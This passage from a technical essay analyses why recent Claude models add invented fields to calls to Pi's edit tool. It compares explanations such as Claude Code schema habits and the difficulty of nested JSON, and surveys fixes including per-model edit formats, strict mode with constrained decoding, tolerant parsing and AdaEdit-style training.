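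A strict harness would reject a call with a stray field, but the model could retry, pass the tests and earn the same reward. Rejection lowers the reward only if the extra call leads to a failure, for example by using up the time limit, or if the developer penalizes invalid calls directly, as the Qwen Team does. So whether the harness is strict or forgiving may matter less in training than Ronacher's account suggests. Anthropic may also penalize invalid calls in training, even though its product repairs them.

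A forgiving harness explains why training would fail to remove the stray fields, but not why the model writes them. Ronacher points to the optional `replace_all` setting in Claude Code, where an edit consists of the old text, the new text and sometimes this setting. The model may have learned that pattern so thoroughly that it sometimes adds another setting in Pi too. Pi's schema doesn't define one, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. This would explain why Ronacher saw so many different names.

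But if the habit comes from Claude Code's schema, the most likely stray field would seem to be `replace_all`, or `replaceAll` to match Pi's style. Neither is among the 16 names Ronacher lists. The models also used Pi's `oldText` and `newText` correctly in those calls, so they had not simply switched to Claude Code's schema.

There is some circumstantial evidence that models have learned the Claude Code schema. An AI model, apparently a Claude model, wrote a small coding agent for Willison and gave its edit tool the fields `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`. But it could have picked up those names from public code, since many programmers have copied Claude Code's tools.

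Anthropic says it trained Claude on the exact signatures of its own tools, which supports one part of the hypothesis more directly. But the company doesn't say whether the training harness removed stray fields, and its statement refers to the documented text editor, whose edit command has no `replace_all`.

The repairs in Claude Code are weak evidence about what caused the mistakes. Anthropic's programmers could have added them because Claude models were already making these mistakes. Even then, the repairs may have contributed to the mistakes in later models by hiding them from training.

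### One wrong comma

Pi's schema is also harder to write than Claude Code's, whatever a model was trained on. Ronacher believes, based on fragments of Claude's internal markup that have leaked into its replies, that the model writes a simple text field, such as `new_string`, as plain text between two tags. It has to write a list of objects, such as `edits`, as JSON inside the tags. If that is right, Claude can write code unchanged into Claude Code's tool, but has to escape every line break and quotation mark for Pi's.

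The invented fields appear right after the most difficult part of this task, writing `newText`, which may be several hundred tokens of escaped code. The model then has to close the string and end the entry with a closing brace. If it writes a comma instead, it has to add another field to keep the JSON valid. Pi's schema defines no more fields at that point, so the model has to invent one.

The whole failure may therefore come from a single wrong token. That would also explain why many of the invented field names are meaningless, since after that token the model has to produce a field name and no correct one exists.

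Docker's coding agent, docker-agent, had a similar problem. In a proposed change to it, trungutt reported that 11 of 53 calls to its `edit_file` tool (21%) had malformed JSON, typically with one extra `}` or `]`. According to trungutt, the files being edited, such as YAML files and shell scripts, contain so many braces, brackets and escape characters that the model loses track of how deeply its own JSON is nested.

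Those calls were invalid JSON, whereas Ronacher's were valid JSON with an extra field. Both errors could still have the same cause. Ronacher thinks Anthropic may already enforce basic JSON syntax outside strict mode. That would block a misplaced bracket but still allow a comma and an invented field. A model that lost track of the nesting could then produce broken JSON in one product and an extra field in another.

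The difficulty of nested JSON explains where the errors occur better than it explains which models make them. Older Claude models wrote the same nested JSON for Pi, and Ronacher didn't see this failure in any of them, so something else must have changed, such as the training or the length and style of the edits that newer models write.

The two explanations are compatible, and Ronacher uses both. Training might make a comma more probable, and a long escaped string might make the choice less certain. But if Ronacher is right about the markup, each field in Claude Code has its own tags, so the model never writes a comma after `new_string` there. It would have to carry over the general idea that an edit can have another option, rather than a specific sequence of characters.

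Developers could separate the explanations with small changes to Pi's schema:

| Change to Pi's tool | If the optional field in Claude Code is the cause | If nested JSON is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add an optional `replace_all` to each entry in `edits` | The model mostly uses that field, and invented names become rare | Invented names remain common |
| Move `oldText` and `newText` to the top level | Extra fields remain common | Extra fields become rare |

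Neither test needs access to Anthropic's training, but both need enough transcripts in which the failure occurs.

### What the model has already read

Removing earlier thinking from the conversation roughly halved the failure rate, so that thinking seems to contribute to the failures. It can't be the only cause, since about half of them remained. Removing it also shortens the conversation, which may explain part of the effect.

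The conversation and the model's training both help explain the failure. The same model added invented fields in Baudis's session but not after a fresh prompt, so the conversation must influence when the failure occurs. But unless the models saw different conversations, the conversation alone doesn't explain why some fail and others don't.

Pi's *Changelog* says that until version 1.3.0, when a user switched models mid-session, Pi sent the previous model's thinking to the new model as ordinary text. As a result, the new model sometimes began to write its own reasoning into its visible answers. If Ronacher tested the older models by continuing an Opus 4.8 session in Pi, they would have seen Opus 4.8's thinking in a different form than Opus 4.8 itself did. He doesn't describe this part of the test, so it's unclear how much this weakens the comparison.

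A model can also copy mistakes that are already in the conversation. edhiblemeer's *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls* describes sessions that ran for hours in a Japanese-language environment. The tag that opens a tool call turned into words such as "count" or "court", and the call's arguments appeared in the chat as text. Once this started, Opus 4.8 kept repeating the corrupted form and did not recover.

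That is one user's report of a different error, but it happened in Claude Code, so Anthropic's models can write malformed calls there even if they are trained in that harness. The report also suggests another way for Pi's errors to multiply, because a rejected call stays in the conversation and may serve as an example for the next one. Ronacher doesn't mention whether Baudis's transcripts already included rejected calls. But copying would probably have repeated the same few field names, and Ronacher saw many different ones.

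### Opus 4.5 and the Codex models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Ronacher found that it adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools, and he came to think that future models would handle almost any tool given good instructions. Claude Code had already been available for months, so the existence of a popular harness can't by itself explain the newer models' errors. The hypothesis therefore requires that Anthropic's training changed after Opus 4.5, for example by relying more heavily on Claude Code.

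Pi's edit tool was also different at that time. It accepted both single and multiple edits until March 29, 2026, when, according to Pi's *Changelog* (2026), `edits` became the only accepted form. The mixture of the two schemas was already causing repeated invalid calls and retries months before Ronacher's report. Ronacher's good experience with Opus 4.5 at its release is therefore little evidence of how the model handled the present schema.

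Ronacher tested every available Codex model except GPT-5.6, which he couldn't access, and none of them added invented fields. OpenAI trains its models to edit with apply_patch, so Pi's search-and-replace tool should be less familiar to them than to Claude. If unfamiliarity were enough to cause invented fields, the Codex models should have been at least as likely as Claude to add them.

Their success fits a narrower version of Ronacher's hypothesis, in which Pi's edit tool is similar enough to Claude Code's to trigger a habit learned there, but different enough that the habit produces calls that violate Pi's schema. A model trained on patches would not have that habit.

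Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's servers restrict JSON tool calls more tightly than Anthropic's do outside strict mode, which would prevent invented fields in any model, however it was trained. Ronacher notes that the format for OpenAI's open-weight models includes a marker that lets a server switch to JSON-only output. The Codex result also covers only invented fields. Ronacher doesn't report whether the models in that result misquoted the file more often with Pi's tool than with apply_patch.

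### Later Claude models

Ronacher didn't test Claude Fable, Anthropic's stronger model at the time, because he wasn't sure whether Anthropic's safety classifiers would silently pass his requests to Opus. His tests also predate the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the case.

Ordinary use of Pi can no longer show much about whether newer Claude models still tend to invent fields. After Ronacher's report, Pi added strict schema enforcement as an experiment in version 0.84.2, then turned it on by default for the edit tool, where available, in version 0.86.0. Pi added Opus 5.5 later, in version 0.87.1, so a user who runs that model with the default settings should see no invented fields, even if the model would still write them without enforcement.

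Pi lets an extension register the edit tool again with `constrainedSampling: false`. A developer could then continue Baudis's session a few hundred times each with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, and count the rejected calls for each model. If Opus 5.5 failed as often as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's later training would not have removed the problem. If Opus 5.5 never failed, the invented fields would look more like a defect in two models than a lasting effect of training in one company's harness.

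## Ways to reduce the mismatch

Developers who build on a commercial model can't change its training, but they choose its tools and write the code that parses its tool calls. Those who train their own models can also change the edit formats the model is trained on.

### Give each model the format it knows

Cursor gives each model the edit format it was trained on, so GPT models write patches and Claude models write string replacements. Heule and Katz say that either model could use either tool, but that the unfamiliar one uses more reasoning tokens and produces more mistakes. Cursor tracks expected errors separately for each tool and model, so it should be able to check this. But it has published no figures for this comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

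The open-source agent OpenCode also chooses editing tools to suit the model. According to OpenCode's *Tools*, supported GPT models get a tool called `patch`, while other models get `edit`, which replaces quoted text, and `write`, which rewrites a whole file. *OpenCode*, an outside profile of the program, quotes source code that hides `edit` and `write` whenever the patch tool is on.

In that source code, the tool still has OpenAI's name, `apply_patch`. OpenCode's documentation now calls it `patch` and puts the text in a field named `patchText`, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide used `input`. A GPT model in OpenCode gets a familiar format with a less familiar schema. If exact signatures matter as much as Anthropic claims they do for Claude, OpenCode loses some of the benefit of using the familiar format.

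Warp added support for OpenAI's Codex models in December 2025, along with the apply_patch edit tool. It had held off on the models because early versions planned worse in its harness and didn't reliably call its file-search tools. Warp reports that edits have been more reliable since the change, especially those that span several files, but it gives no figures. It also reports that Codex models scored 3–5% higher than the standard GPT models, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit tool.

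To support apply_patch, Warp had to change both its harness and its app. Warp also switches to another model when the chosen one is unavailable, so it had to make patches and string replacements work together. Each additional format needs its own description, applier and tests. A bug in one applier is also harder to notice because it affects only some of a product's users.

Not every developer matches the edit format to the model. The open-source agent OpenClaw turns on apply_patch for every model by default, though users can restrict it to models they name.

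### When the model avoids the edit tool

A model may also edit files without the edit tool. Cursor (2025) found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes wrote a short Python script when it struggled with an edit. Codex models have few tools during training, so they learn to search, read and edit files through the terminal.

For the `cart.py` task, such a script might look like this:

```python
text = open("cart.py").read()
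text = text.replace("total = 0", "total = 0.0")
open("cart.py", "w").write(text)
```

Python's `replace` changes every match, so this script also edits `subtotal()`. An applier that required a unique match would have rejected the same edit. The harness also records the script as a successful terminal command, so edits like this can lower the edit tool's error rate while doing more damage.

Cursor gave its tools names and definitions closer to their terminal equivalents, such as `rg` for searching, and told the model to prefer a tool over a terminal command whenever one exists. Cursor doesn't report how often the model still wrote scripts after these changes.

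### Switching models in mid-conversation

Giving each model its own format causes a problem when the user changes models partway through a task. If GPT-6.2 Astra has made ten edits with apply_patch and the user switches to Claude Opus 5.5, Cursor replaces the prompt and tools, but the conversation still contains the ten patches. The new model might imitate them and call a tool it doesn't have.

Heule and Katz describe several ways to deal with this:

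| Method | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Tell the new model that it is taking over, and not to call tools that appear only in the history | The model still reads a history unlike its training |
| Summarize the conversation before the switch | The summary can lose important details |
| Give the task to a subagent, a second agent with an empty history | The subagent starts without the earlier conversation |
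| Keep the same model for the whole conversation | The user gives up the other model's strengths |

Switching models also makes the next turn slower and more expensive. Providers cache their processing of earlier text so that they don't have to repeat it at every turn, but each model needs its own cache. A summary reduces both the delay and the expense because the new model has less to read. Cursor generally recommends staying with one model unless there is a reason to switch.

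A harness could also translate the old edits into the new model's format. The context and minus lines of a patch become `old_str`, and the context and plus lines become `new_str`. But if the patch for `weight()` names the function after `@@` and changes only `total = 0`, `old_str` occurs twice in the file, so the harness has to add the function's first line to make the match unique. A patch that deletes or renames a file has no equivalent in `str_replace`.

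### Enforce the schema while the model writes

Strict mode removed the invented fields in Ronacher's tests of Pi. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* confirms that this mode uses constrained decoding.

A developer turns it on by adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition. It prevents most malformed calls, but it has no access to the file:

| Mistake | In strict mode |
|---|---|
| An invented field, such as `requireUnique` | Can't occur |
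| A missing `path` | Can't occur |
| The text "2" where the schema requires a number | Can't occur |
| A call to a tool that the developer didn't offer | Can't occur |
| A call that stops at the output limit | Can still occur |
| Old text that isn't in the file | Can still occur |
| Old text that occurs twice | Can still occur |
| New text that leaves out a line the file needs | Can still occur |

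Strict mode could therefore stop a Claude model from calling apply_patch after it takes over from a GPT model. But strict mode can't require a longer quotation, because its schemas don't support a minimum text length, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

Anthropic turns each schema into a grammar before the model can use it, which delays the first request. It then keeps the grammar for 24 hours after the last use. Complicated schemas take longer to compile, so Anthropic limits each request:

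| What Anthropic limits | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Tools in strict mode | 20 |
| Optional fields, across all strict schemas | 24 |
| Fields that accept more than one type, such as text or nothing | 16 |
| Time to compile the grammar | 180 seconds |

A request can stay within the first three limits and still fail with an error that the schema is too complex. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so ten optional fields could make that part about 1,000 times as large. Anthropic suggests making fields required, flattening nested structures, and using strict mode only for tools where a bad call causes real problems.

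An edit tool is a good candidate for strict mode, and a developer can make it strict on its own because only strict tools count toward the limit of 20. Pi's first experimental version covered four tools, for reading, editing and writing files and running commands. Ronacher guesses in *Better Models* that the limits keep Claude Code from using strict mode, but under the current rules Anthropic could turn it on for the edit tool alone.

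Anthropic's current integration with Amazon Bedrock doesn't support strict mode. The older integration does, but it supports models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so a product that runs newer Claude models on Bedrock needs another way to handle invalid calls.

Ronacher also warns that constrained decoding can reduce the quality of a model's output. It forces the model to continue from a token it might not have chosen, although in Pi's case that token was usually just a closing brace. He reports no loss of quality in his tests, but he only counted invalid calls and didn't check whether the model solved its tasks.

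### Accept imperfect calls

A harness can also repair a call after the model writes it, as Claude Code does when it accepts `old_str` for `old_string` and drops unknown fields. This works with any model and needs no support from the provider.

The savings depend on how often calls fail. If 20% of calls are invalid, as in Baudis's session, and each retry has the same chance of failing, an edit takes an average of 1 / (1 - 0.2) = 1.25 calls. For a 400-token edit, that averages 100 extra tokens, plus the delay and the failed calls left in the conversation. If 1% are invalid, the average is about four extra tokens.

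Mapping one parameter name to another is fairly safe if both have the same meaning. The harness should still reject a call that contains both `path` and `file_path` with different values, because either path could be the intended one.

Dropping a field is riskier because the field may have had a purpose. Suppose the model quotes only `total = 0` from `cart.py` and adds a field that the tool doesn't have. After the harness drops it, the result depends on the applier:

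| Dropped field | Applier that requires a unique match | Applier that takes the first match |
|---|---|---|
| `"replace_all": true` | Returns an error | Changes only line 2 and reports success |
| `"requireUnique": true` | Returns an error | Changes line 2, although the model asked for a unique match |

The strict applier limits the harm in both cases, but it doesn't make every field safe to drop. One of the field names Ronacher saw was `in_file`. If a model used it to name a different file from the one in `path`, dropping it could send the edit to the wrong file. The applier would still accept the edit if the quoted text occurred exactly once in that file.

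A safer harness would drop only fields known to be harmless, such as an empty `newText2`, and reject the rest. It could also mention the dropped field when it reports success, so that the model sees the correct schema without having to redo the edit.

Some harnesses also try to repair the quoted text. *Add batch editing capabilities to Edit Tool (#648)*, a change to Google's Gemini CLI, describes an edit tool that, if the old text isn't in the file or occurs more than once, tries to correct it before returning an error. This has the same danger as fuzzy matching.

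Ronacher objects to tolerance mainly because a forgiving harness may reward sloppy calls during training. That objection doesn't apply to a developer who only uses a finished model, unless the model's maker later trains on that developer's sessions.

### Train a model to choose between formats

A developer who can train a model can teach it more than one format. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to pick whichever of two formats needs fewer tokens for each edit, a method they call AdaEdit.

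The choice matters because their block and function formats quote a whole piece of code and then rewrite it. In `cart.py`, the line `total = 0` isn't inside a loop or other control structure, so both formats rewrite all of `weight()`:

```diff
@@ ... @@
-def weight(items):
-    total = 0
-    for i in items:
-        total += i.grams
-    return total
+def weight(items):
+    total = 0.0
+    for i in items:
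+        total += i.grams
+    return total
```

The diff uses ten lines of code to change one, while the complete file has eleven lines. If each function takes 30 tokens and the header and signs add 12, the diff takes 72 tokens, while rewriting the file takes about 60. If the file had a third function of the same length, rewriting it would take about 90 tokens, more than the diff.

To prepare the training data, a program writes each known edit both ways and keeps the shorter version:

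```
training answer = shorter of (complete new code, diff)
```

The main training set had 59,091 Python edits, and the diff was shorter in about a fifth to a quarter of them. Each prompt ended with the start of a code block, which the trained model continued with either `python` or `diff`, so it had to choose a format before writing any of the edit. It had no rule for choosing, so it had to learn from the examples which edits suit which format.

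The models that could choose did about as well as copies that always wrote complete code. These are average scores over five sets of Python tasks:

| Model | Complete code only | Blocks or complete code | Functions or complete code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 52.2% | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.1% | 57.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 63.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% |

On a JavaScript test, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 56.6% when it always used ordinary hunks, a weaker format, and 65.0% when it could choose between hunks and complete code.

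Cheng and colleagues measured the savings on 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, again with the 7B model:

| Format | Solved | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete code | 39.8% | 648 |
| Ordinary hunks | 33.8% | 613 |
| Ordinary hunks or complete code | 33.0% | 433 |
| Blocks | 38.7% | 570 |
| Blocks or complete code | 37.9% | 466 |
| Whole functions | 40.8% | 547 |
| Whole functions or complete code | 40.7% | 482 |

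With whole functions, the choice saved 26% of the tokens without lowering the score. With blocks, it saved 28% but lowered the score by about two points. Cheng and colleagues report savings of more than 30% on long code, but the longest program in this benchmark has only 1,544 tokens. Savings should be far larger for a small edit to a file as long as Davineni's, which has about 9,300 tokens. On short code, diffs can be slower. With ordinary hunks, the model needed more tokens on average to complete its first hunk than to write the complete code.

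Larger models that had not trained for this task chose badly. Cheng and colleagues gave three of them a description of the block format, one example, and an instruction to use the shorter option:

| Model | Chose the shorter format | Produced no valid change |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained to choose | 91.0% | 0.7% |

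DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B often wrote standard unified diffs instead of the format in the prompt, and the applier couldn't use them. In *Diff-XYZ*, GPT-4.1 answered a request for a unified diff with V4A. Both results fit the idea that a model falls back on a format it knows. GPT-5's much lower failure rate suggests that a strong model can learn a new format from one example, although GPT-5 still often chose the more expensive option.

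Training also has drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues used eight high-end GPUs to retrain all of each model's parameters. When they trained on a second dataset, every trained copy was slightly worse at fixing bugs than the original model. They attribute this to the model forgetting some of what it knew.

### Markers that also appear in the code

Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of writing each hunk. The first lists all the old lines and then all the new ones, as in the example above. The second mixes unchanged lines with the changes, as a unified diff does. The third uses search-and-replace markers. These are Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's average scores after training on each:

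| Size of each change | Old lines, then new | Mixed with unchanged lines | Search-and-replace markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hunks | 54.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| Blocks | 56.0% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Whole functions | 57.3% | 47.7% | 56.7% |

Search-and-replace was about as accurate as listing the old and new lines, but Cheng and colleagues rejected it because it can fail when the code contains the same text as a marker. For example, authors of Markdown files sometimes underline a heading with equals signs. Under the seven-letter heading "Changes", that line can be identical to the `=======` between the old and new text:

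```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
Changes
=======
Fixed the cart total.
=======
Changes
=======
Fixed the cart totals.
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

An applier that splits the block at the first `=======` would search for only the word "Changes" and put the rest of the block into the file as new text. Cheng and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but such collisions are probably rare in ordinary code. A tool call with separate fields for the old and new text avoids them, as does a format with a plus or minus sign at the start of every line.

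The apply_patch format in Bölük's test also mixes unchanged lines with changes. Mixed hunks scored 12 points below complete code even after training, while ordinary hunks in the old-then-new style scored less than three points below it. So apply_patch may be harder in itself than the smaller gap suggests, and lack of practice may explain less of Grok 4's trouble with it.

### Practice with several harnesses

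AdaEdit teaches a model to choose between two formats it has practiced, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test the model on an unfamiliar edit tool. Training on several harnesses is a more direct way to try to make a model flexible, but the results so far are mixed. Le and colleagues found that training in four harnesses produced no significant gain in a fifth.

Thangarajah and colleagues' comparison is slightly more encouraging. Nex-N1, which was trained on several formats, beat its original model in all four harnesses, while SWE-Lego, which was trained in only one harness, did not. But SWE-Lego did far better than Nex-N1 in mini-SWE-agent, so variety in training doesn't explain the whole pattern.

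Warp found the Codex models of late 2025 much more robust in other companies' harnesses than earlier Codex models, while Ronacher found newer Claude models worse than older ones with Pi's edit tool. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has explained these changes, so it's unclear whether Codex improved because of more varied training or greater general ability.

A developer who wanted a flexible model could vary the edit tool between training attempts, changing the field names, the nesting and sometimes the format. The successful attempts would then share little except the skills every tool needs, such as reading the schema and copying text exactly. To test whether this worked, the developer would have to keep one edit tool out of training, then compare the model's performance on it with that of a copy trained for just as long on a single other tool.
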